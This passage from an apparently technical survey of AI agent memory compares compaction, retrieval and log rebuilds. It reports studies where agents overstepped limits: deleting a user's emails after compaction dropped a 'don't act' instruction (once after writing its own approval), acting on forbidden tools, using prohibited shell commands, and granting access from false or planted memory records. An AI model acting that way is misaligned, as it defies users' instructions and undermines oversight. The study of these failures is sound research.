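*MGMem* (Huang, Tong and Xia, 2026) narrows the gap with a better index. It uses a conventional language parser to pick out the people, places, objects and activities in each stretch of conversation, and links each one to every stretch that mentions it. No model rewrites anything, so the same log always gives the same index, and the answering model receives five stretches of the original conversation. On LoCoMo, MGMem answered 75.9 per cent of questions correctly, against 73.3 for EMem, a system whose index a language model writes. The right stretch was among the top five for 84 per cent of questions, so the answering model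 did not receive it for about one question in six. It was among the top ten for 89 per cent.

Such a miss is hard to notice because the model writes an equally fluent answer from whatever the search returned. GAM's check in step 6 catches some misses, but only when the model can detect that something is missing. In the example with Ana, the notes would look complete without the nut allergy.

### When a periodic rebuild suits better

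A standing memory is safer for facts like the allergy, because the agent should see "Is allergic to nuts" before every recipe, even when the question gives it no reason to look. The same goes for instructions such as Du's rule about the production database. If a periodic rebuild finds these facts and instructions in the log, it can keep a short list of them in every context, and the agent can search for details that matter only occasionally.

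Another reason to build memory in advance is speed. GAM took 12 to 18 seconds per question on HotpotQA, while the systems with ready-made memories took less than one second. Most of GAM's delay comes from its repeated rounds of searching, since plain retrieval in the study by Zhou and colleagues took only about a second, including the answer. A ready-made memory also helps when the context must be very short or the answering model is small. With Qwen3-1.7B, memory systems beat plain retrieval on LongMemEval at every context size tested.

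Searching from scratch every time users ask about the same things is wasteful, and each search may miss the evidence. MemSIF therefore stores a fact permanently once several parts of the history support it and several questions have needed it. In a test with Qwen3-4B on LoCoMo, this raised accuracy from 73.1 to 75.6 per cent and cut the tokens per question from 3,364 to 3,052. The stored facts are also derived memory, but they link to their sources, and a later rebuild can check them.

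The answers to some questions aren't in any particular passage. If the user asks how their cooking has changed over the year, five pages won't be enough, and reading the whole log for one question is slow. GAM's weakest results on RULER, a test of long-context skills, were on tasks that combine information from across the text, where it got 42.5 per cent correct using GPT-4o-mini. A rebuild reads everything anyway and can write the overview once for many readers. But an overview written in advance may not be good. On BEAM-100K's summarisation questions, the best of the six memory systems scored 45.1, below plain retrieval's 51.6.

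## What a kept record restores in long tasks: progress, rules and goals

Most tests of log search used questions about past conversations. An agent in the middle of a long task also has to remember how far it has got, what it must not do, and what the task is for. The most direct experiment on progress suggests that keeping the full record makes little difference.

### Saving the full context didn't raise scores

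In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built five compaction methods into OpenCode and compared them on long tasks. The baseline was self-summarisation, in which the agent's own model wrote each summary. The second method did the same, but the program first saved the entire context to a file and told the agent where to find it. The other three cleared old tool outputs, removed the model's earlier reasoning before summarising, or had a smaller model write the summary.

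The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from scratch by studying a running copy, and in PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model. Salle and colleagues used three papers, two programs and six training tasks. They ran each task twice in each setting, so a PaperBench average comes from about six runs.

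With compaction set at 160,000 tokens, no method beat ordinary self-summarisation by more than the margin of error on any benchmark. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored close to their usual levels when the context was saved, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. With so few runs, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, and chance may explain part of GPT-5.3-Codex's drop.

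Salle and colleagues don't report how often the agents opened the saved file, so the agents may hardly have used it. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave a coding agent a memory store with four notes relevant to its task, working tools for reading them, and guidance on using memory. The agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. This was only a single run, but it shows why saving a file on disk is a weak test of what the record could contribute. In a rebuild, the program makes a model read the record, whether or not the agent thinks to look.

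Another explanation, from Salle and colleagues, is that the agent's progress is already in its files. After a compaction, an agent can reread the code it has written and run the tests again, and the objective hasn't changed since the first message. When they lowered the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000, GPT-5.4 went from about 2 compactions per run to about 15, with no clear effect on its scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score did fall, from about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above to 0.38 at 160,000. On ProgramBench, where nearly everything the agent needs is in files, its score stayed flat.

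Rereading adds work. In nine coding runs that Saha analysed, agents read something a second time in 61 cases, and in 24 of these they had first read it before a compaction. All nine runs still passed their tests.

Files help less when the answer depends on almost everything the agent has read. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a compacting agent built on GPT-5. It scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of web research questions, but 0.1 on a version of OOLONG that requires comparing nearly every line of the input with the others.

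### Rules that exist only in the conversation

Under the rules in the ProgramBench prompt, the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear once, in the first message, and none of the agent's files contains them.

Salle and colleagues had another model check which rules each summary still stated. On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

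Some of the rise between the first and thirtieth summaries may come from which runs reached a thirtieth summary. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the later averages probably include more runs by GPT-5.3-Codex, which loses the most. But Salle and colleagues point out that nothing restored a rule once a summary had dropped it. Rebuilding from the original record could restore it, because the first message still contains all three rules.

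Instructions to coding agents show a similar pattern. Salle and colleagues took 44 real sessions from the SWE-chat dataset and had a model extract 269 instructions that still applied when the program compacted the context. The summaries that followed kept 81 per cent of them. They lost only 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer from a half-finished feature what the user wanted, but it can't tell from the code that the user said not to touch the payment module, for example.

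A missing rule does no harm if it never becomes relevant, and the study found little evidence that agents broke missing rules more often than rules the summary had kept. In ProgramBench runs with no broken rules before the first compaction, agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had left it out (0.6 per cent) and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it (0.3 per cent), a difference small enough that it could be chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, so a better summary couldn't have prevented those violations.

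### When a missing rule leads to a forbidden action

The effect was much larger in a test that gave the agent an easy way to break the rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) based this test on an incident reported in February 2026, in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted a user's emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

Wang and colleagues gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which ones to delete. The request included the words "don't act until I tell you to", but the agent had a working delete tool. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user, who never approved a deletion, told the agent to continue. The researchers made 20 of these summaries and continued from each one five times, with a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going",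 for 100 sessions in total.

The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of them. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (about 37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 per cent). The effective sample is smaller than 100 because groups of five sessions shared one summary, so the 25 sessions that kept the instruction correspond to only five summaries.

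When the scripted user repeated the instruction just after compaction, with the same summaries and mailbox, the number of sessions in which the agent deleted email fell from 30 to 13. Restoring the rule to the context therefore helped a great deal, but didn't guarantee that the agent would follow it. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Even a perfect rebuild of the agent's memory might not have prevented these deletions.

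In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled what the summary contained. They tested five models on simulated office and engineering tasks in which ordinary code decided the effect of every action. In one task, the operator asked the agent to inspect a failed software deployment and plan a return to the previous version, without carrying out the plan. If a preliminary check failed, the agent was to report this and wait. The check always failed, and a tool for changing the live system then became available.

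Across four such tasks, shortening the context did no measurable harm as long as the summary kept the rule. In 100 runs per condition, agents never took the forbidden action with the full context or with a summary that included the rule, but they took it in 87 per cent of runs with a summary that left the rule out.

Ying and colleagues left the rule out on purpose, so the 87 per cent figure shows how much can depend on a rule but doesn't measure how often real summaries lose one. They also chose four tasks that had produced many violations. Across all ten tasks in that part of the study, the violation rate without the rule was 62 per cent. In an earlier part with six other tasks, agents broke the rule in 9 per cent of runs even though they could still read it.

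So few missing rules led to violations in ProgramBench partly because its agents could go for hours without needing the internet, whereas the simulated agents had a forbidden tool available just as the permitted method stalled.

### A rebuild can lose the rule again

To recover a rule from the first message, the model must have that message in its input, which a rebuild ensures, and must copy the rule into the new memory. Wang and colleagues measured the copying step with a set of tests called CONPACT.

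Researchers put 15 different instructions, one at a time, into histories of about 100,000 tokens each, using 50 histories from each of three sources: ordinary chats, tool-using agents and web research. A program then compacted each history once. On average, the methods tested kept 17 per cent of the instructions. With longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent in its best setting and 6.7 per cent in its worst.

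These summaries all came directly from the original messages, so the losses are first-pass errors that a rebuild by the same method would repeat. The test was severe, since the open-weight models mostly reduced 100,000 tokens to fewer than 900, and the histories were largely separate conversations joined together. But results weren't much better on instructions that had been in the material from the start. No method kept more than 29 per cent of the 126 constraints from real software requests.

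Summarisers kept more instructions when the input was shorter. At 10,000 tokens, the better methods kept about 90 per cent of the instructions in the tool-using histories. This favours splitting the log into small parts during a rebuild, although each later merge gives the model another chance to drop a rule. The summarisers also kept instructions near the end of the history more often, but a rule that governs a whole task usually comes at the beginning. Asking the summariser specifically for such instructions helped, but it still kept fewer than 40 per cent of them in the chat histories.

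In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) repeatedly compacted 20 real configuration files for coding agents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt behind Claude Code's compaction command, aiming to halve the text each round. After one round, 53 per cent of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10 per cent remained.

Much of that loss may come from lack of space. In a separate test, a single compaction to a tenth of the original length kept only 24 per cent of the rules. If a rebuilt memory has to be as short as the fifth summary, it may also lose most of the rules. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many rules a rebuild would preserve.

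Saha's test shows that an agent may soon lose a fact it has recovered. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to audit 64 source files in one long session with a 100,000-token limit. At the start it read ten invented facts, such as a code for a build freeze, from a file that Saha's program then deleted. The session was compacted 108 times, and 106 of the summaries contained none of the ten facts. The other two were consecutive and came after one of the agent's searches happened to bring the facts back into its context. The next summary omitted them all.

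The agent still listed all ten at the end, because it searched the program's saved session files for them, using shell commands that its instructions prohibited. It recovered the facts from this kept record only once the closing task required them, and an agent that has forgotten a prohibition has no such reason to look it up.

In a second run, the program itself put notes with the ten facts into the context after each of the 138 compactions, and the agent again listed all ten at the end. Yet 85 of the summaries, including the first three and the last 72, contained none of the facts, even though they had been in the text the model was summarising. Saha ran each version only once, using Saha's own memory program, so the exact rates mean little. But the result makes it hard to rely on a summariser to pass on a rule that a rebuild has restored. For example, the first compaction on Monday might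 remove the internet rule that a rebuild restored on Sunday.

### Copying rules word for word

A safer design keeps rules in a separate list, which the program adds to the context after every compaction without having a model rewrite it. Wang and colleagues built a version in which a small model reads each user message as it arrives and picks out instructions meant to last. It writes each one as a single sentence, with a short quotation from the message as evidence, and the program adds it to the list.

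The list kept between 90 and 95 per cent of the instructions, depending on the type of history. Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow them, using questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer. The model chose the compliant answer about 54 per cent of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and 93 to 96 per cent of the time with the list added. The sentences in the list have depth one, and a program could reduce this to zero by storing the user's own words.

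Zerhoudi and colleagues use a classifier to sort every line of an agent's memory by type, then copy the lines it marks as rules word for word. After five rounds, 96 per cent of the rules the classifier had recognised remained. This score doesn't measure how many rules the classifier missed.

Rules phrased as statements of fact are the most likely to be missed. "I'm allergic to nuts, by the way" contains no command, so it is harder to recognise as a rule than "Never recommend nuts". When Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules as plain statements, GPT-5.4-mini recognised 62 per cent of them. It recognised 90 per cent when prompted instead to judge how much more dangerous some action could become if the agent lost that line. In a medical test with 200 scenarios, the version using this second prompt kept 95.5 per cent of the safety facts, compared with 81 per cent for an ordinary summary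 by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A rebuild can check the list by going through the whole log again, perhaps with a better classifier, and finding the allergy that the first pass missed. The program can then copy the user's sentence into the list, where no later summary can change it.

Copied instructions can become outdated when the user changes a rule. Wang and colleagues describe how their program adds instructions and avoids duplicates, but not how it removes one. If the user says on Tuesday that the agent may now use the internet, the list may still contain Monday's rule against it. The program should record that the new message replaces the old one, because models given both don't always use the right one. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the relevant messages for 306 questions from LongMemEval. The model got 36 wrong, and two judge models agreed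 that in 16 of these it had used the wrong version of a fact.

The list should not be the only protection against actions that can't be undone. An agent may ignore a rule it has just read, as in the 13 sessions where the agent deleted something after a reminder. Ordinary code can block deletions until the user approves them, and this works however poor the agent's memory is.

### How rewriting selects among goals

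A summary also determines which goals the agent continues to pursue. After many rewrites, the memory contains mostly what models tend to copy, which may differ from what mattered most to the user.

The SWE-chat results give an idea of how strong this selection could be. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that every later summary loses instructions at the rate Salle and colleagues measured.

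| Kind of instruction | Kept after one summary | Kept after five, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | 94% | 73% |
| How to work | 64% | 11% |
| What to leave alone | 63% | 10% |

If a user gave equal numbers of instructions about what to build and what to leave alone, the memory would contain about seven "build" instructions for every "leave alone" instruction after five rewritings. A rebuild applies the model's preference only once, so the ratio would be about three to two. The real effect is probably smaller, since a prominent instruction may survive every rewriting and users repeat themselves. It is still worrying because the agent remembers what to build better than what to leave alone.

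A summary can also turn the user's goal into a stronger one. In one of the inbox sessions, the user had asked for suggestions about what to delete, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Ying and colleagues wrote a similar change into their summaries. The operator had asked for a plan to return to the previous version, but the summary gave the objective as getting the live system working again. When the same summary also kept the operator's prohibition, the agents didn't touch the live system. Keeping an exact copy of a rule can therefore limit the damage when a summary misstates the goal.

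Sometimes an agent pursues a goal that has no source. Saha's audit plan had sixteen phases, but late in the second run the agent skipped two of them and invented others, including "Phase 52: Files 203–206", although there were only 64 files. The invented plan was repeated in later summaries, and the agent searched its old transcripts 37 times for a specification that didn't exist. Nobody had put the plan in the notes, though the ten facts recorded there stayed intact throughout.

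A rebuild from the user's messages would have removed Phase 52, because the user never mentioned it. But a rebuild from the whole log might have kept it, because by then the agent had repeatedly referred to the invented phases in its own messages, and a summariser could easily mistake these references for evidence of the plan. This is one example of the wider problem of false entries in the log.

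The author field in the log helps separate the user's goals from the agent's own aims. A program can require each user goal to link to a message from the user or operator. Agents still need aims of their own, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, and these can go in a separate list, each linked to the user goal it serves. If the agent can't name such a goal, the program can drop the aim or ask the user. Goals also need to be checked against their sources like any other statement, since "delete the spam" could link to a message that only asked for suggestions.

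### What researchers have measured about goal drift

Lam and colleagues define goal drift as behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases that have built up in memory, but they don't measure it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a simulation of stock trading. The models mostly kept to the goal of maximising a fund's profits, even under pressure to do otherwise. But when they had to continue from the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of returning to the goal. Memory rebuilt from original records could pass on drift just as summaries could, because the log of an agent that pursued the wrong goal for a week contains many bad examples.

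*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the tool calls that agents make with no memory, with neutral memories and with biased ones. Biased memories made the calls much worse for every model and memory system in the study, even when they were only a small share of what the agent retrieved. Neutral memories did little harm, so the damage came from what the memories contained, and removing biased ones should help.

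Neither study rebuilds a memory from a log, and searches have found no study that measures how rebuilding affects goal drift. A suitable test would start three agents from the same point in a long run, one with the latest rolling summary, one with a rebuilt memory, and one with a rebuilt memory that includes the user's goals and rules word for word. Researchers could then count how often each agent did something the user had not asked for or had forbidden.

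## Errors that a rebuild does not remove

The agent that invented "Phase 52" mentioned it repeatedly in its own messages, so the invention was in the log as well as in the summaries. A rebuild can make memory agree with the log, but the log may contain the results of earlier mistakes, false statements from outside, and facts that no longer hold. Two models may also read the same entry differently.

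### How a mistake in memory gets into the log

Suppose the meal-planning assistant also orders the user's groceries, and its memory still contains "Loves very spicy food". On 7 and 14 April, the assistant adds ghost peppers to the weekly order without asking. The shop confirms both orders, and the program logs the confirmations as tool results.

On 20 April, the program rebuilds the memory without the old summary and doesn't count the agent's own messages as evidence about the user. But it still includes the shop's order confirmations, which are accurate. The model receives one remark about mild food from early March and two recent orders of ghost peppers, and it writes "Used to prefer mild food, now buys ghost peppers every week". This would pass a check against the log, because the log contains both orders.

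The assistant orders peppers again on 21 and 28 April. At the second rebuild, on 4 May, the log has four orders and still only one remark about mild food, so the model writes "Regularly cooks very hot food". The program discarded the original summary two weeks earlier, but the apparent evidence for that summary's mistake has since doubled from two orders to four.

The program could catch this by tracing each confirmation back to its cause. Each confirmation follows from a tool call that the agent made without a request from the user, so the orders are evidence of what the agent did, not of what the user likes. To trace this, the log needs a column that records what each entry follows from, as well as one for its author.

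An error can also last because the agent stops gathering evidence that could correct it. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent gets repeated timeouts from an online service, records in memory that the service failed, and avoids it in later sessions. The log then contains the timeouts and no later attempt, so a rebuild would probably reach the same conclusion. The paper's proposed system keeps several possible conclusions, each with a probability that new observations raise or lower, so the agent may eventually try the service again.

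### Experiments on feedback

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this kind of feedback "error reproduction". A faulty lesson influences what an agent does, and a model later draws the same lesson from the record of those actions. They tested several kinds of memory with three open-weight models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a text-based simulation of school science tasks). Each agent did ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and the researchers then tested it on new tasks with its memory frozen.

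| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Full records of earlier attempts | 53.5% |
| Lessons drawn from the attempts | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Full records, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

In another comparison, the researchers varied only what happened to the guidance after a task. Storing it for later use lowered success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. Like the JITMem results, this result supports keeping records rather than lessons, but it doesn't show that errors pass through the records.

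Wang and colleagues tested whether harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons. They flagged a lesson as harmful if agents did at least 5 points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of six settings, lessons drawn from attempts in which the agent had seen a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. But agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, which would make those lessons look harmful when they aren't. The researchers call the result an association and don't report how many lessons were in each group. Their best design keeps the records of all attempts, so bad guidance can still affect later guidance through the actions it led to.

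In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) studied what happens when language models' own writing is returned to them as source material. The models wrote short articles about twelve factual matters, such as where NASA held a briefing, using a packet of accurate and false reports. After two rounds, Liu made two copies of each group of writers. For three more rounds, one copy's packet included its own two latest articles, while the other's included external reports instead, with the same word limit.

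In the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the writers' own articles came back, compared with 85 of 96 otherwise. But fewer articles endorsed the claim when the writers' articles came back, 14 compared with 22. Instead of stating that the briefing was in Houston, an article might report that most community posts placed it there. That wording is more cautious, but it still passes the whole false claim to the next writer. The increase in articles containing the claim might have been larger if the false claims had been less common at the start, since six of the eight reports that stayed in every packet were false.

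Liu also tried removing the false detail, such as the name "Houston", from articles before they went back to the writers. Across two samples, the writers included the false claim without rejecting it in 71 of 96 later articles when the detail stayed in, and in 72 of 96 when Liu removed it. Many of the articles had no detail that Liu could remove under the study's rules, which weakens the test. The writers could also still find the claim in the external reports. Similarly, removing an agent's own remarks from its log won't help much if the same false claim keeps coming in from other sources.

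### Marking observations apart from the agent's own assertions

The obvious remedy is to mark what the agent observed separately from what it asserted, and to base statements about the user or the world only on observations. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, show why this matters for permissions. In their tests, one model kept a memory of who may do what, and another acted on it. After each request, they logged the acting model's decision, and the first model updated the memory from that log line. A control copy of the memory got the same number of updates, but from empty notices, so any difference between the copies came from the content of the agent's own log. Across their tests, the researchers traced false permissions to two mistakes. The first model either treated a restatement from a source without authority as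 a change of permission, or failed to store a real change. A log line about the agent's own decision could lead to the first mistake.

One of their safeguards, a source filter, keeps a permission only if every source it cites comes from someone entitled to grant it. Ordinary code can apply this rule, which would reject a permission that cites an agent's report of its own decision.

A mark doesn't help unless it separates true records from false ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions from a store of records and add their answers to it, with no deletions. When 90 per cent of the records were false at the start, the store usually either cleaned itself or became almost entirely false. Marking where records came from changed nothing unless the marks were correlated with truth. In the grocery example, "tool result" is a poor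 mark because the shop's confirmation is genuine. "Action that the user asked for" would be better.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter for consistent answers made things worse, because it favoured the majority answer, which was false. The timing of adding verified records mattered more than the number added, since the first few steps largely settled the outcome. This suggests checking a new memory before the agent has acted on it for long.

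Showing the marks to a model also isn't enough, because the model may ignore them. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave agents a memory that wrongly listed Alice as an administrator and had them decide on requests for access. All five models wrongly granted 77 per cent of the requests. Adding an "unverified" label lowered this to 18 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 71 per cent with Llama 3.1 70B, but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5 72B. Telling the agents not to trust the memory stopped all the wrong decisions, but they then passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When three of the models could also check a reliable staff directory, they decided every case correctly.

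A program should therefore apply the marks itself, by refusing any statement about the user that rests only on the agent's words or on actions the user didn't request. The model still needs to read the agent's messages to understand the user's replies. If the agent asks "Are you allergic to sesame too?" and the user answers "Yes", the model needs the question to interpret the answer, but the statement in memory should link to the user's reply.

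### False and planted records

Other false entries come from errors in what the agent read. A user may get a date wrong, a web page may contain an error, or someone may write a document to mislead the agent. The log accurately records these false statements as the agent read them.

Rebuilding gives such an entry more chances to get into memory. Suppose each reading has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning the entry into a remembered statement. With a rolling summary, a model reads the entry once, so the risk is 10 per cent, although the statement may then stay in memory for a long time. With monthly rebuilds, a model reads the entry twelve times in a year, and the chance that the statement gets into memory at least once is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent. Each time, the statement stays only until a later rebuild leaves it out.

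Rebuilding from the log can restore tentative wording that a summary dropped, but it can't add doubt to a lie that someone stated confidently. Kwon gave two memory programs, mem0 and LangMem, a passing remark that Alice had become an administrator. Both rewrote it as plain fact in every trial, while a store that kept messages word for word never did. The wording also affected decisions. Agents wrongly granted 81 per cent of requests when Alice was recorded flatly as an administrator, but between 0 and 40 per cent when she was recorded as "probably" being one.

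The log is most useful once someone discovers that an entry is false. The program can then exclude that entry and use the provenance links to find everything based on it, as in the example of the wrong door code. In a rolling summary with no links, nobody can reliably tell which sentences came from a particular web page. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents can record their evidence, recommends storing the previous version, the source and the reason with each memory update, and marking anything later found invalid.

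According to the survey, recovery also requires links through tools and actions, not just between texts. If an agent changed a supplier's bank details because of a forged letter, excluding the letter leaves the changed details and the resulting payments in the log. The program has to find these too, or the next rebuild may treat the payments as evidence for the forged account number.

The system usually needs a second, independent source to discover that an entry is false. Liu points out that many documents may be rewrites of a single account. If five web pages copied the same press release, a program should count them as one source, which requires a record of where each page got its information.

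### Facts that have stopped being true

The meal-planning user once had 20 minutes to cook on Thursdays and now has plenty of time. Both statements were true when the user made them, and both stay in the log. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests how different kinds of memory perform after such changes. Its benchmark, MERIT, has agents use tools for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user gives the agent a fact, revises it in a later session, and then needs the agent to act on the latest version. For example, they might agree on a refund and later change the amount.

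The table shows the range of success rates on these tasks for three agent models in all three areas. Without memory, the agents succeeded at almost none of the tasks.

| Memory | Success on revised facts |
|---|---|
| Full history in time order | 100% |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 80–100% |
| List of facts that new values overwrite | 70–100% |
| Search for relevant passages | 30–95% |

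An advantage of rewriting a summary is that the model normally removes the old refund amount when it adds the new one, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. A search may return both amounts without showing which is current. In an earlier round of tests with GPT-4.1-mini, the search results included the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

A rebuild that ignores the order of entries could lose this advantage. But the full history in time order did at least as well as the rewritten summaries, so a rebuild doesn't have to do worse. Each series had only about five sessions, so the summaries had little time to drift.

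Rewriting did much worse in the tests by Cerruti and colleagues, where genuine changes were mixed with misleading ones. In one case, a manager allowed a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limited the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". Rewriting copied that category into the memory, although an accounting record can't grant permissions. The acting model could then order refreshments.

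Histories had between 5 and 18 sessions, and seven models were each used as the memory writer. When the model updated structured records after each session, agents carried out 27.7 per cent of unauthorised requests. Rebuilding the records from the full history every three sessions instead reduced this to 4.3 per cent, and agents still carried out 96 per cent of legitimate requests. This is close to a direct test of periodic rebuilding, although even the longest history was short compared with months of use.

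The benefit depended heavily on when the last rebuild took place. In a smaller test on purchasing, agents carried out 2.5 per cent of unauthorised requests when the last rebuild came after the misleading messages, but 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Searching for related earlier messages during ordinary updates made no difference, so the errors came from how the model interpreted the new message rather than from lost information.

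Reading the whole log in order also becomes less reliable as the log grows. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, gave models a log of permissions that people had granted, withdrawn and restored, and asked whether a service could act now. Qwen2.5 14B scored 83 per cent after 8 events and 48 per cent after 256, where guessing would score 50. When the same model kept a running list of current permissions and rewrote it every 16 events, its score also fell to the level of guessing. The final list mentioned the permission in question in only 8 of 80 cases, even though the lists had space left.

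The model correctly interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines when shown one at a time. Guo and Guo therefore had the model turn each line into a structured event, such as "withdraw service A's access to database B", and had ordinary code apply the events in order. With this arrangement, the model answered 80 per cent of questions correctly after 256 events.

Larger models can read longer logs before they fail. On logs of 256 events, gpt-oss-120b scored 95 per cent. With 1,024 events, it scored 87 per cent when it read the log and 99 per cent when it read the list that the code had built. Newer models may handle even longer logs, but reading the whole log for each question still uses far more tokens than reading the list.

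Guo and Guo also prove a limit for methods that choose log lines without regard to their order. Suppose the log contains *m* changes to one permission, alternately granting and withdrawing it, and a search keeps *b* lines. Swapping the last two changes reverses the correct answer. If the search keeps neither of those two lines, the model sees the same text in both cases and can only guess. The chance that the search keeps at least one of them is no more than 2*b*/(*m* − 1), so the average error is at least

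½ − *b*/(*m* − 1).

With 21 changes and 5 retained lines, even a perfect reader would be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Including dates with the retained lines doesn't help, because the decisive lines may be missing. A program can avoid these errors by keeping the last valid change to each permission.

A rebuild can use the same method, with a model extracting dated changes and code applying them. *WorldLines* (2026) describes a similar memory for robots. Each fact has an object, a property, a value, a source and a time, and the program treats the newest value as current and keeps the history. For the meal planner, "time to cook on Thursdays" would have two values, and the newer one would go into the memory.

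This is harder in ordinary conversation because a program has to identify which statements are about the same thing. "I want something really hot tonight" shouldn't replace "I like mild spicy food", even though it is newer. Authority also complicates the order, because Guo and Guo's rules let a senior source override a junior one. If the model mistakes a junior source for a senior one, the wrong entry can block correct changes for a long time. A second rebuild with the same model may well repeat the mistake, but a better model could fix it.

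Some facts expire without a record in the log. In Kwon's tests, mem0 and LangMem both updated Alice's role when it came up in the conversation that she was no longer an administrator. When she lost the role outside the conversation, both kept the old fact, and agents wrongly granted about 70 per cent of requests. A rebuild wouldn't help, because no entry records the change. The agent has to check the current role before it acts.

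Rechecking every conclusion is slow, but a system can instead record what would make each one invalid. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a memory that stores the grounds for each decision, such as the version of a rule that a document passed. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as rechecking every decision and took 37 per cent fewer checks, but it works only to the extent that the model records the right reasons.

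### Different readings of the same log

A rebuild may produce a different memory even if the log is accurate and no new event has occurred. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this with most hosted models. *Inquest* (2026), which describes an agent for finding bugs, explains one reason. The service processes several requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. A different order slightly changes the rounding, which can occasionally lead the model to choose a different word. Everything after that word may then differ.

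Average scores vary little between repeated runs of the same memory system. *MemCode* (2026) reports that one system's scores on LoCoMo differed by at most 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 1,540, across repeated runs at temperature zero. *MEME* (2026), another benchmark, reports a standard deviation of at most 2 points in overall accuracy for each of four memory systems over five runs.

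Individual answers vary more than these averages suggest. *SubtleMemory* (2026) ran six memory systems twice from start to finish. Between 4 and 9 per cent of individual results differed between the runs, but gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so overall scores changed by only 0.85 percentage points on average and 1.59 at most. Some of the variation in individual results came from answering and grading the questions, not from building the memory. Even so, a stable average doesn't guarantee that a rebuilt memory will contain a particular fact, such as a user's nut allergy.

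A change of model can make a much larger difference, as Joshi's comparison of two memory writers showed. A designer can detect such changes by comparing versions of the memory, if both versions cover the log up to the same entry. Any difference must then come from the model, the prompt or chance. To rule out chance, the designer can apply Jarmak's test and compare the difference with the usual spread between runs of the old model and prompt.

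Comparing the rebuilt memory with the old one doesn't show which is right. Suppose the user wrote "Wow, that vindaloo was hot!" The old memory has "Enjoys very hot curries" and the new one has "Found the vindaloo too hot". Both link to the same message, and both are reasonable readings of it. A newer model isn't necessarily right about this user, and further runs may only show which reading the models produce most often.

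When the log is ambiguous, a program could keep the old reading until new evidence arrives or a person decides. This stops the memory from changing for no apparent reason, but it also lets an old mistake survive the rebuild. It would be safer to mark the preference as uncertain and have the assistant ask the user before it next suggests a vindaloo. The program can then log the answer, which gives later rebuilds clearer evidence.

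## What rebuilding costs in storage, computation and context length

Each full rebuild processes a longer log than the last, so a schedule that costs almost nothing in an agent's first month can cost thousands of dollars by the end of its first year. The example here is a hypothetical agent that logs 50,000 tokens a day for a year, with totals calculated from list prices.

### Storing the log and reading it once

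After 365 days the log contains 18.25 million tokens, or 73 megabytes of text at about four bytes a token. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists $0.10 per gigabyte per day for files that its search tool can reach, with the first gigabyte free. The text alone would take more than fourteen years to fill the free gigabyte. Preparing the whole year's log for search by meaning would cost 37 cents with OpenAI's cheapest embedding model, at $0.02 per million tokens.

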